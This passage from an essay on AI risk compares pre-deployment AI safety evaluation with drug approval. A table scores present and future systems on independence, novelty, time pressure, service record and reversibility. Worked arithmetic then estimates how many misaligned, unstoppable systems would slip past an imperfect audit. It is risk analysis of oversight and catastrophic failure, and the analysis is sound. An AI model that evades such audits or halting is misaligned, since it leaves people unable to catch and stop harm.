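| Independence | Weak but improving: developers mostly assess themselves, with some outside testing | Unknown, and outsiders may find the evidence harder to check |
| Novelty | Moderate: most models resemble the one before | High: new abilities, and opportunities that no earlier system had |
| Time pressure | High: new models sometimes arrive weeks apart | Probably high, unless developers or governments slow the pace |
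| Service record | Long for everyday use, very short for dangerous opportunities | None at first, apart from the record of weaker systems |
| Reversibility | Fairly good: a developer can usually withdraw a model or restrict it | Possibly none after a serious failure |

The comparison with drugs is reasonable for present models. Later evidence can overturn a developer's low risk rating, but the rating may still be good enough for many ordinary uses. OpenAI says it can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so it can act quickly if someone notices a problem.

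The comparison does not hold for a system that nobody could stop. Suppose 99% of such systems were aligned, a generous assumption, and auditors missed a quarter of the misaligned ones. About 0.27% of the systems that passed would then be misaligned. If a mistake would kill 6.5 billion people, relying on that audit would do more good than harm on average only if an aligned system saved more than about 17 million lives. Supporters of rapid progress could reasonably hope for benefits that large from cures for major diseases, but a more careful audit would usually delay those benefits rather than prevent them. And if only half of such systems were aligned, about one in five of those that passed the same audit would be misaligned.
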